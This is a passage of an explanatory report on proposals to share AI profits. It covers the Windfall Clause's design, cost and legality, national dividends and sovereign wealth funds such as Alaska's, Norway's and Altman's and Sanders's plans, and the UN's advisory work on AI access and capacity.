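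The function does better on incentives. Because each rate applies only to profits within its bracket, the total rises smoothly, and a signatory always keeps at least half of any extra dollar. But the jump from 1 to 20 per cent rewards firms for spreading profits evenly over time. A firm that earned 2 per cent of gross world product one year and nothing the next would owe more than eleven times as much as one that earned 1 per cent in each year.

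### Other ways to write the formula

The simplest changes are to adjust the rates and thresholds or to replace the brackets with a rate that rises continuously, though the public would find a continuous rate harder to follow. A larger change is to base payments on the firm's market value, the total price of its shares, instead of its profits. A firm can lower its reported profits by spending more, but it has little reason to lower its share price. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he increasingly favoured this version. But investors often value a company highly years before it makes any money, so a firm might owe large sums without any profits to pay them from.

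The formula could also set a smaller obligation for firms that seem more likely to succeed, because the same promise has a higher expected cost for them. Another variant is modeled on OpenAI, which at the time capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Once investors reached such a cap, any further profits they would have received would go to the distributor instead. This would directly limit the gains of the few shareholders who would otherwise become extremely rich, but it would also create a class of owners who can receive nothing more.

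Finally, the firm could hand over shares instead of cash. It might give a non-profit bonds that convert into shares only if the firm earns a windfall, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that this design would keep signatories attractive to new investors. In the online discussion of *FHI Report*, a summary they posted for the effective altruism community, a commenter called Larks, who had worked as an equity analyst, doubted that the form of payment mattered much, because shareholders lose equally in both cases. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and a company that has to issue $1 billion of shares can cancel the effect by buying back the same amount. O'Keefe replied that later feedback favoured issuing a special class of nearly worthless shares, which rank behind all others, on the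 day of signing and holding them in trust.

### What the promise would cost today

The Windfall Clause may be cheap for a firm to sign, even though the firm could later owe hundreds of billions of dollars a year. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the present cost by imagining a firm in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060. The firm would pay $488.12 billion every year forever if it succeeded, and nothing if it failed.

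A payment due far in the future costs a firm less than one due today, because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. The calculation uses a discount rate of 10 per cent, roughly what internet software companies paid for capital, and multiplies a payment due in t years by (1 − 0.1)^t. The first payment is 41 years away, and 0.9^41 is about 0.0133, so it counts as $6.5 billion. Adding the later payments, each worth nine-tenths of the one before, brings the total to $64.9 billion. The firm has a one in a hundred chance of paying, so the expected cost is $649 million.

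Discounting at 10 per cent normally means dividing by 1.1 for each year, or multiplying by 1/(1.1)^t for a payment t years away. Multiplying by 0.9 each year is the same as discounting at 11.1 per cent, and the small difference compounds over 41 years. With the standard formula, the whole stream of payments is worth about $108 billion, and the expected cost is about $1.08 billion.

This changes the report's main comparison. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away the equivalent of $414 million in 2010 prices. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the clause would cost a signatory only about 60 per cent more than that, but the corrected figure is about 160 per cent more.

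But the comparison also makes the clause look too expensive, and this flaw outweighs the first. Gilead's $414 million was one year's giving, whereas the $1.08 billion covers every payment the signatory might ever make. At the same discount rate, giving $414 million every year forever would have a present cost of about $4.1 billion, nearly four times that of the clause.

The clause looks cheap mainly because the payments are far in the future. With the same 1 per cent chance and the same annual sum, moving the first payment from 2060 to 2030 would raise the corrected estimate from $1.08 billion to almost $19 billion. A firm that signed in 2019 and expected advanced AI within a decade or so would have made a much larger promise than the report's example suggests.

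Ramiro, a commenter on *FHI Report*, asked some accountants and reported that international accounting rules would probably class the obligation as a liability with only a remote possibility of coming due, which a company does not have to disclose. If he is right, signing would not hurt a firm's balance sheet for many years. O'Keefe welcomed the suggestion but wanted an accountant to examine it.

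### The argument from company law

The legal argument also rests on the low expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where more large American corporations are incorporated than in any other state. Delaware lets corporations make charitable gifts, but directors must act in the company's best interests, and a shareholder might sue them for giving the company's money away.

Courts decide such cases under the business judgment rule. They defer to directors who had no personal conflict of interest, informed themselves reasonably and rationally believed that the decision would benefit the company, regardless of how it turned out. Goodwill and better relations with employees count as benefits, even if nobody can measure them. *The Windfall Clause* identifies a handful of modern challenges to corporate giving, none of which had led an American court to strike down a gift.

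Delaware courts also require a gift to be "reasonable", and for guidance they look to the federal tax code, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of its taxable income. *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990) shows how loosely they apply this guide. The case concerned a company's donation to a museum that would house its chief executive's art collection. One side valued the gift at 7 per cent of the company's net income and the other at 15 to 17 per cent. The court found the gift reasonable without deciding which figure was right, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision.

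Under the illustrative brackets, a signatory's payments would exceed 10 per cent of its profits once those profits passed about 1.9 per cent of gross world product. A shareholder could argue that payments of this size had become unreasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should assess the commitment as of the day the directors made it, multiplying the possible cost by its probability and discounting for time.

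"The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" compares the clause with stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options at 6 cents a share. When he used them in 2012 and 2013, he gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been an absurd salary for 2005, but nobody thinks the grant was unlawful, because the options had little value when Facebook granted them.

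The analogy supports the claim about timing well, but it is weaker evidence that the bargain is a good one. Facebook's options secured the continued effort of the person running the company, while a windfall clause would bring a company only goodwill. That difference probably would not matter in court, because the business judgment rule is so lenient. However, *The Windfall Clause* warns that judges might depart from precedent when faced with such a novel contract.

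If signing is lawful because its expected cost is low, a firm on the verge of AGI probably could not justify it, as O'Keefe acknowledged in the Future of Life Institute interview. Signing is therefore easiest to justify legally for the firms whose promises are least likely to matter.

A promise to make a gift is often unenforceable because the giver gets nothing in exchange. O'Keefe and colleagues see two ways around this. The distributor could take on duties of its own, such as publicising the firm's generosity, which would make the agreement an ordinary contract. The promise could also be enforced as a charitable pledge. Many American courts enforce such pledges when the charity could be expected to rely on them, and courts in New York and California enforce them if someone has actually relied on them, for instance by setting up an organisation to receive the money.

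The deadline for lawsuits also protects the contract from shareholders, who generally have three years from the signing to challenge it. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a Delaware court held that carrying out an old contract does not restart that period. A shareholder who wanted to stop the payments would therefore have to sue while the payments still seemed very unlikely. Even a shareholder who sued in time and won on the main issue might not be able to stop them, because Delaware courts rarely cancel the contractual rights of an innocent party such as the distributor. Making an extremely powerful firm obey a court would be a separate problem.

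The analysis of Chinese law is preliminary because none of the authors is an expert in it. China's Company Law directs companies to "bear social responsibilities", which appears friendlier to corporate giving than Delaware law, but the phrase is an aspiration that courts do not enforce. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are also incorporated in the Cayman Islands, where courts seem to give directors about as much freedom as Delaware's do. O'Keefe added in the interview that what the Chinese government would tolerate in practice might differ from what the law permits.

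### Where the money would go

O'Keefe and colleagues give far less detail about spending the money than about raising it, but they name four aims for a distribution system. It should be effective, doing as much good as possible with each dollar. It should be accountable, so that officials cannot favour their friends or their own countries. It should be legitimate, giving the people it serves some voice in it. And it must secure the firms' buy-in, because otherwise there will be no money to distribute.

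Three sketches in the report's second appendix show that these aims conflict. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund puts effectiveness first and would give the public little say. A panel of experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to projects backed by strong evidence. To prevent corruption, the managers would live in different countries, vote anonymously and have no power to approve grants that mainly benefit their own nation. The fund's charter would also let an outside party sue managers who strayed from its purpose.

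The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. A trust is a legal arrangement in which managers hold property for beneficiaries, who can sue them for mismanaging it. Because one trust for eight billion people would be unmanageable, O'Keefe suggested in the Future of Life Institute interview that there could be one for every 100,000 people or so, which would mean about 80,000 trusts. The arrangement is easy to understand and treats everyone alike, but equal shares do less for the poor than targeted spending would. The report cites GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which rated malaria prevention and deworming more cost-effective than cash grants.

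Under the AI for Good Fund, an oversight body would finance teams that use AI to pursue the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a list of targets for ending poverty, hunger and other problems. Each team, or "pod", would cover an area such as health or infrastructure. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives would sit on the oversight body. Because the world's governments have already agreed to the goals, the fund would need to settle fewer arguments about what counts as good. But its money would go to AI projects even where a well or a vaccine would do more.

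Each sketch includes a benefit for the firm. The Wellbeing Fund could require grant recipients to publicise the firm's role. The Windfall Trust could buy the firm or its assets, which would return some of the money to investors. The AI for Good Fund could accept AI services from the firm instead of cash, but only if a pod asked for them. These terms may help persuade firms to sign, but they are hard to reconcile with accountability, because a fund that advertises its donor and buys its donor's products will struggle to look independent.

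### Innovation, taxation and antitrust

A promise to give away future profits could make a firm less eager to earn them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up very little of a firm's value today, and that signatories would keep at least half of them. They add that the public has paid for much of the research and education behind AI, and that more innovation is not always better when other people bear the risks.

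Larks, the former analyst, found these answers weak. He pointed to the Chamley–Judd result in economic theory, which holds that the best long-run tax on capital is zero, because taxing capital discourages investment and slows growth until everyone is poorer. He gave the example of an investment that returns 20 per cent before tax. If corporate tax takes a quarter of that and the clause takes half, the firm keeps 5 per cent and will probably not invest. The example uses the clause's top rate, which would apply only to a firm with profits above a tenth of gross world product. At the clause's 20 per cent rate, the firm would keep 11 per cent.

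His point about timing is harder to answer. A firm might sign while a windfall is improbable, as it was in 2020, because the expected cost is tiny. Years later, once a windfall is within reach, the firm might find its incentives sharply reduced, and the low expected cost at signing would have no bearing on how it behaves.

In his replies on *FHI Report*, O'Keefe conceded that he was not an economist and had not known some of this literature. He also agreed that the clause would reduce innovation somewhat, though he thought the benefits probably outweighed the loss. The two still disagreed about whether high profits are a fair target. Larks argued that being very profitable harms nobody, so if AI causes harm, governments should charge for the harm itself. O'Keefe compared the clause to a petrol tax that pays for roads. Petrol use is only a rough measure of wear on the roads, but the two go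 together, and he expected the same of windfall profits and dangerous AI.

O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxing the windfall would have more democratic legitimacy than relying on private gifts, and that governments are better at collecting money. The conference version of *The Windfall Clause* concedes that taxation "might be overall preferable". The case for the clause is mainly practical. Its supporters need to persuade only a few companies, not a majority of voters, and a contract can send money anywhere, while a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. If a legitimate global tax came into force, O'Keefe and colleagues would let an independent body release signatories from some or all of their obligations.

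Larks noticed a tension in this argument. The report promises governments that the clause will not stand in the way of taxes, but tells firms that it could protect them from taxes. O'Keefe answered that both were true. A private contract cannot stop a state from taxing anyone, but it may make the state less inclined to. If so, some of the money for the rest of the world would come from citizens of the firm's home country, who would otherwise have received the tax revenue. Tax deductions could have the same effect. Under the American rules that the report describes, the $488 billion payment would be just within the limit for deductible gifts, provided that the distributor qualified as a charity. The firm's tax bill would then fall by about $102 billion, so the US Treasury would in effect pay about a fifth of the donation.

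Antitrust enforcement, in which governments act against monopolies, would address the concentration of profits more directly than the clause, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that it would be available. American law allows a company to be a monopoly and charge monopoly prices, as long as it does not gain or keep that position through anticompetitive conduct. If AI turns out to be a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could, one company might legally take the entire market. The clause would at least share out some of the proceeds. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it might also make the monopoly easier to regulate, by leaving it less money for lobbying.

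The Windfall Clause could also make regulation harder. If everyone on Earth received payments that rose with the firm's profits, any regulator who forced the firm to lower its prices would also cut those payments. *The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* lists this protection among the attractions for firms, noting that people who expect to benefit might press governments to leave a signatory alone. Customers may get a poor deal, because they would pay the full monopoly price and get back only their portion of perhaps a tenth of the profits, shared with everyone else.

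Ramiro proposed a version of the clause that firms might find more appealing, in which rival AI companies would insure one another's shareholders. Whichever firm won would compensate investors in the firms it had ruined. Each company would then have a selfish reason to sign, much like the contenders in the race model who agree to share the prize. O'Keefe replied that others had expressed interest in such an arrangement, but that it might run into antitrust problems.

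## National dividends and public wealth funds

A government can share a firm's profits without the firm's consent by taxing the firm or owning part of it, then paying citizens from the proceeds. Such schemes usually keep the money in one country, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the windfall to reach the whole world.

The argument for national schemes starts from the division of income between labour, which earns wages, and capital, which earns profits, rent and interest. A hypothetical country produces $100 billion a year, of which $60 billion goes to wages and $40 billion to owners of capital. AI then raises output to $150 billion, but wages fall to $45 billion while owners' income rises to $105 billion. People who live on wages are a quarter poorer, although the economy has grown by half. A public fund that owned a third of the capital would receive $35 billion a year, more than twice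 what wage earners lost.

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade feared that automation would make a few owners extremely rich while many others worked for low wages as their servants. He wrote that the state could either tax gifts and inheritances to spread private property more widely, or own much of the country's capital and pay everyone an equal "social dividend". In *Agathotopia* (1989), he suggested that the state own about half of the capital without running any of the businesses.

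Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, applied the argument to robots in *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World* (2015). A machine that does someone's job makes that worker richer if they own it and poorer if somebody else does. Freeman mostly wanted employees to own shares in the companies they worked for. That would help staff at a factory that automates, while a public fund would also help a translator who loses her customers to an AI company that never employed her.

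A fund that held shares in every AI company would also avoid a weakness of the Windfall Clause, which would collect little if several firms split the profits. The fund would pay out most when profits were high, which is when wage earners would need the money if AI had taken their work.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid a citizen dividend, an equal payment to every resident out of common wealth, since 1982. When large-scale oil production began in the 1970s, legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25 per cent of mineral royalties and related income into a permanent fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. The first deposit was $734,000.

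The fund held $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). Over the previous year it received $535 million in royalties and earned $10.1 billion on its investments, so oil now contributes little to its growth.

Each year the state may withdraw up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value over the last five completed financial years. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) puts that average at $79.9 billion for the year that began in July 2026, which gives a limit of $4.0 billion. The money pays for dividends and public services, and the fund now supplies about two-thirds of the state's annual revenue.

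The dividend therefore competes with schools and roads for state money. It once followed a formula based on the fund's recent returns, but lawmakers have set it in budget negotiations since 2017, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). In 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 and lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) put the total cost at $685.3 million, about 18 per cent of that year's withdrawal from the fund, and noted that dividends since 2020 had been larger in election years. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 in energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's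 *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

A fund has to be very large before it can support anyone. Alaska's holds roughly $134,000 for each dividend recipient. If the state paid out the whole $4.0 billion, leaving nothing for services, each recipient would get about $5,800 a year.

### The dividend and employment

People who get money without working might choose to work less. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, looked for this effect in Alaska. Nearly everyone in the state receives the dividend, so there was no similar group without it to study, and they compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska". This was a weighted average of other states, chosen to resemble the real Alaska between 1977 and 1981 in employment, age, sex, education and industry. For employment, the states were Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. In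 both the real and the synthetic Alaska, 63.9 per cent of people aged 16 and over had jobs before the dividend. Any gap between the two after 1982 would be the estimated effect of the dividend.

Between 1982 and 2014, employment in Alaska averaged only 0.1 percentage points higher than in the model of the state without a dividend. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Jones and Marinescu repeated the exercise 1,836 times for states and years in which no dividend had begun, and about 94 per cent of these trials produced a larger one. The share of Alaskans working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 per cent, and only 2 per cent of the trials produced a gap as large. Married women accounted for much of the increase.

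Research on lottery winners implies that the dividend should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that recipients spent the money locally, which created enough jobs to offset the loss. In support, they found signs that people worked less in industries that sell to the rest of the country, but almost no change in industries that serve local customers.

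The study is good evidence against a collapse in employment, but it cannot exclude a modest fall. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a drop of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, which includes the loss that the lottery research predicts. The part-time result is less certain, because it shrinks and loses statistical significance when researchers match the states on more characteristics. The payments were also small, averaging about $3,900 a year for a family. An AI dividend large enough to live on might change behaviour much more, and any new taxes used to fund it would have their own effects.

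### Norway's fund

Norway also invested its oil and gas revenue in shares, but it does not send cheques to its citizens. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) describes the fund as belonging to the Norwegian people, represented by the government and parliament. The fund was worth 22.01 trillion kroner, or about $2.35 trillion, on 30 September 2026, according to Interfax's *Суверенный фонд Норвегии в III квартале получил отрицательную доходность* (2026). That is roughly $420,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people.

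Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a guideline to spend, on average, only the fund's expected return after inflation, which they have put at 3 per cent since 2017. At the fund's present size this would be about $71 billion a year, or $12,600 per person. The money goes into the state budget and reaches Norwegians as hospitals, pensions and lower taxes, so the benefit depends on what parliament chooses to fund. Alaskans can spend their dividend, which is much smaller, on anything.

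The fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's shares. Its largest holdings include Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Alphabet, so Norway already shares in the AI industry's gains and losses without having a leading AI company of its own. The managers now test the fund against a hypothetical "AI correction", one of four scenarios in Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026) that would cut its value by between 20 and 37 per cent.

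### Proposals before 2023

Neither model shows how a country without oil should fill a fund. In a 2016 essay, former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis proposed that every company put some of its shares into a common trust when it first sells shares to the public. The trust would pay a "universal basic dividend" out of the returns. Companies that had already listed their shares would owe nothing, so the fund would start small.

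Two think-tank plans from 2018 drew on more sources of money. In *Our Common Wealth*, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, proposed a fund financed by sales of public assets, wealth taxes, a levy payable in company shares and some borrowing. The IPPR expected the fund to reach £186 billion by the end of the 2020s and to give people a single payment of £10,000 when they turned 25. In *Social Wealth Fund for America*, Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project preferred a yearly dividend. Every American adult would own one share of the fund and could not sell it, so nobody could give up a lifetime of dividends for immediate cash.

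Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic nomination for US president in 2020, proposed a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for each adult. It involved no public ownership. Its main funding would come from a 10 per cent value-added tax, which businesses pay at each stage of production and largely pass on to customers. If businesses passed on the full tax, someone who spent $120,000 a year on taxed goods would pay back the whole dividend. The dividend would cost $3 trillion a year for 250 million adults. Yang's campaign expected the new tax to raise about $800 billion and relied on other taxes, savings on existing benefits and economic growth for the rest.

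A robot tax is a tax on machines that replace workers. In 2017 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, suggested that if a robot replaces a factory worker paid $50,000, the government should tax the robot about as much as it had taxed the worker. He wanted to spend the money on jobs that need people, such as teaching and care for the elderly, instead of on a dividend. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in the same year. Such a tax needs a definition of a robot, which is difficult to write for assembly-line machines and much harder for software that does part of many people's jobs. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), concluded that a government should tax robots only while workers who trained for routine jobs are still of working age, since younger people can choose other careers.

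In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would tax companies and land. The table compares the six plans.

| Proposal | Tax base | Rate | Payment | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varoufakis, 2016 | Shares in newly listed companies | A percentage, not specified | Whatever the shares earn | Everyone |
| Gates, 2017 | Robots that replace workers | Similar to the tax on the worker's pay | None; the money pays for other jobs | Workers in teaching and care |
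| IPPR, 2018 | Public assets, wealth and company shares | Several | £10,000, once | People turning 25 |
| Bruenig, 2018 | Mostly company shares | Several | A yearly share of the fund's returns | Every adult |
| Yang, 2020 campaign | Mostly consumer spending | 10% | $12,000 a year | Citizens over 18 |
| Altman, 2021 | Large companies and private land | 2.5% of their value each year | About $13,500 a year after a decade | Citizens over 18 |

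### Altman's arithmetic

Altman preferred to tax market value because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. Companies would usually pay by issuing new shares, and landowners would pay in dollars. Cullen O'Keefe, who also leaned toward using market value for the Windfall Clause, read a draft of Altman's essay.

The calculation has four steps.

1. In 2021, American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumes that both double in ten years, to $100 trillion and $60 trillion.
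2. The tax makes these assets less attractive to own and lowers their value by 15 per cent, from $160 trillion to $136 trillion.
3. A tax of 2.5 per cent on $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion a year.
4. Divided among 250 million adults, this comes to $13,600 each, which the essay gives as about $13,500.

The result depends on companies and land doubling in value. If neither gained any value, the same calculation would give $6,800, and if only companies doubled, it would give $11,050. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 per cent a year. Altman says that companies have grown at this rate on average over the past century, but admits that land has historically risen somewhat more slowly.

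The $13,500 payment also implicitly depends on AI speeding up the economy within ten years, although the essay presents faster growth as a bonus. To ease the transition, the full 2.5 per cent rate would apply only once the economy had grown by half after the law was passed. Altman notes that the last such increase before 2020 took 13 years. At that pace, citizens would not yet be receiving the full payment after a decade.

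The figure looks optimistic for two other reasons. The tax would apply only to companies above a certain valuation, but the $50 trillion includes all companies. The calculation also does not adjust for inflation. Altman expects AI to make most things cheaper, which would increase what the payment could buy. If prices instead rose by 2 per cent a year, $13,600 would buy only what about $11,200 bought at the start.

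Altman's fund would distribute its income every year, so it is closer to a tax than to Alaska's endowment. An endowment that paid $13,500 a year to each of 250 million adults from a 5 per cent annual withdrawal would need $67.5 trillion, more than all American companies were worth in 2021. A yearly tax can start paying people far sooner, but a 2.5 per cent rate would take about a third of the growth of a company whose value rose by 7.2 per cent a year. Altman accepted that the rate had to stay well below companies' growth, and suggested a constitutional amendment to stop voters from raising it repeatedly.

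### The revival of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) for the United States. His administration also took stakes in companies, including the chipmaker Intel. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that called for a national public wealth fund, seeded partly by AI companies, and for taxes on automated labour, The Next Web (2026) reported. In August the company awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and challenge its proposals, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

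Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June. His bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on leading AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue, as described in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. Sanders valued the resulting fund at about $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent a year would distribute $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 per American. A seven-member commission would hold the voting shares, giving the public a say in company decisions, and could block those it thought harmful to the country. Under Altman's plan, new share issues would take about 28 years to halve the original shareholders' stake.

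By July, OpenAI was discussing a 5 per cent stake with the US government for a possible fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Mint's *U.S. Govt May Get 5% Stake In OpenAI*. That stake alone would pay very little. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the government would own $50 billion of it, and paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give each American about $7. For the payments to be noticeable, other companies would have to contribute on a similar scale.

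Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. If the public owned shares in a company, restricting it would cost the public money, as with windfall payments, and the government might also feel obliged to rescue it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes, arguing that critics overlook their "civic dividends". The Sanders commission could be an example of such a benefit if its members were willing to vote for safety at the expense of the payments.

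The comparison with oil is also weaker than supporters suggest. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies differ greatly from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. Alaska collected royalties on minerals, whereas Sanders would take shares from people who already own them. Alaska and Norway also used their funds to move out of oil and into thousands of other investments, while the Sanders fund would put $7 trillion of public money into a single industry. If that industry paid small dividends, the fund would have to sell shares every year to raise $350 billion in cash.

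In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in August 2026. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne 2026) proposes that the fund help build the country's AI infrastructure as well as share the returns. In October, Cameron still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation, and neither Byrne's proposal nor the American talks had produced a working dividend.

### Where the payments stop

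All these schemes pay the citizens or residents of one country, while a few countries earn most of the income from advanced AI. In an essay quoted in Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?* (2026), Sanders argued that because AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity", people everywhere should gain from the money it makes. Under that argument, a Kenyan novelist whose book was used to train a model has the same claim as a novelist in Vermont. But Sanders's bill would pay only Americans, so the Kenyan would receive nothing.

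Defenders can reply that only states have the power to tax, and that a working national scheme is better than a global one that no institution can enforce. Sharing worldwide would also make the payments very small. Sanders's $350 billion would come to about $44 for each of eight billion people, and Altman's $3.4 trillion to $425. But $425 would be a large sum in a poor country such as Ethiopia, where output per person was about $1,270 a year when Dennis and colleagues calculated what AI subscriptions cost there. The money would do far more good there than in the United States, so the objection is strongest against those who defend dividends as a way to relieve poverty.

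Other governments could also tax AI companies. Altman proposed a test based on how much of a company's revenue came from America, so that companies could not avoid his tax by moving abroad. Brazil or Nigeria could apply the same test to the revenue that an American company earned from its citizens. They would collect much less than the United States, because their citizens spend less on AI, and a company could withdraw from a small market instead of paying.

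Countries can follow Norway and buy shares in foreign AI companies without anyone's permission, but they first need savings, which Norway got by selling oil. To pay every Ethiopian $100 a year from a fund that spends 3 per cent annually, Ethiopia would have to set aside about $3,300 per person, more than two and a half years of national output.

A country that hosts AI companies could instead reserve part of its fund for people abroad. A tenth of Sanders's annual payment would be $35 billion and would cost each American about $100 a year. Voters would have to approve this when their own jobs might be at risk, and most rich countries already fall short of the UN's target for foreign aid.

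## The United Nations case for access and capacity

A national dividend is no use to a country that has no AI companies to tax and no savings to invest. The digital-development tradition at the United Nations starts with these countries. Its supporters argue that such countries lack internet connections, computing power, data and skills now, and that filling these gaps would help them more than a claim on profits that may never arrive.

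### Why the gaps might matter more than the profits

Suppose a farmer in south-western Nigeria wants to ask an AI system, in Yoruba, why her cassava leaves are turning yellow. She needs a phone, electricity and a signal. Somebody must have recorded and transcribed a great deal of Yoruba speech for the system to understand her. A developer has to rent computing power to adapt a model to local crops, and an agronomist has to check its advice. If any of these is missing, the service fails, however good the model is. Speech is already an obstacle, because leading speech-recognition systems have an error rate above 60 per cent in Yoruba, compared with below 6 per cent in English, according to Gates Foundation figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026).

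Cash would solve only part of the farmer's problem. An equal share of the payment in the Windfall Clause's main example would be about $61 a year, enough to buy her mobile data but not a Yoruba speech recogniser. Speech recordings, fibre-optic cables and university departments cost a lot to create but little to share, so individuals rarely pay for them and someone has to fund them for everybody.

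The argument is stronger if the windfall is decades away. O'Keefe and colleagues set their example in 2060, and a country that went until then without engineers or officials who understood AI would be badly placed to use a windfall when it came. Building capacity early may also attract more money. UN Secretary-General António Guterres notes in his report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), that countries with the least AI capacity find it extremely hard to borrow from private investors. If a modest grant gives such a country some computers, trained staff and a national plan, development banks and companies may finance the next stage.

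Governments seem to share this priority. Participants submitted more than 1,500 written contributions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Mediafax's *Semnal de alarmă la ONU* reports that governments ranked institutional capacity first, while most other groups ranked the safety of AI systems first. But the priorities it lists do not include a share of AI profits, so the ranking does not show that governments would reject one.

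The argument gives poorer countries a good reason to seek capacity first, but not to give up a claim on profits, since a government could also spend a windfall on cables and recordings.

### From digital cooperation to an advisory body

The UN made this case about the internet before it made it about AI. In 2018 Guterres appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, led by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. Its 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, recommended that every adult have affordable access to digital networks by 2030, along with digital financial and health services. The panel also wanted countries to share digital public goods, such as open-source software and open data.

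Guterres built on these ideas in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, where he also proposed an advisory body on AI. Two billion people are still offline, so the world is far from the 2030 target.

The UN advisory body began work in October 2023 with a 12-month mandate. It had 39 members from 33 countries across every region, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a Zimbabwean-born executive at Google. The members also included employees of Microsoft and OpenAI.

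The 39 members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI came from so many countries that no country could dominate, but about 160 of the UN's 193 member states had no citizen on it. Members served in a personal capacity, so they were free to disagree with their governments, but no government had to act on what they agreed. The body was asked to analyse how the world governs AI and to recommend improvements. It had no power to regulate or to raise money.

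### The interim report and what changed

The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (December 2023), contains five guiding principles.

1. AI governance should be inclusive, "by and for the benefit of all".
2. It should serve the public interest.
3. It should develop together with data governance and promote data commons, which are pools of data that many people can use.
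4. It should be universal, adaptable and open to companies and civil society as well as states.
5. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments, such as the Sustainable Development Goals.

The principles on inclusion and data deal most directly with sharing. Like Bostrom's common good principle, the inclusion principle requires that everyone benefit, but its use of the word "by" also gives everyone a claim to take part in the decisions.

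When it announced the report, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) presented seven functions for international institutions as its central proposal. The table marks the functions that concern access or benefits. It also matches each function with the closest recommendation in the final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

| Function proposed in 2023 | Access or benefits? | Closest recommendation in 2024 |
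|---|---|---|
| Assess where AI is heading | No | Scientific panel |
| Make national and regional rules compatible | No | Policy dialogue |
| Develop standards for safety and risk | No | Standards exchange |
| Help countries use AI for economic and social benefit | Yes | Capacity development network and global fund |
| Cooperate on talent, compute, data and open models | Yes | Capacity development network, global fund and data framework |
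| Monitor risks and coordinate emergency responses | No | Voluntary reports of incidents, within the policy dialogue |
| Secure compliance with agreed rules | No | None |

The remaining recommendation of 2024 was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six.

Between the two reports, the advisory body held 18 topical sessions with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions. Some respondents complained that the interim report had not explained how companies' use of training data threatened people's rights and concentrated economic power, and the data framework was partly a response to them. The body also developed the general idea of cooperation on compute and talent into proposals for a network and a fund.

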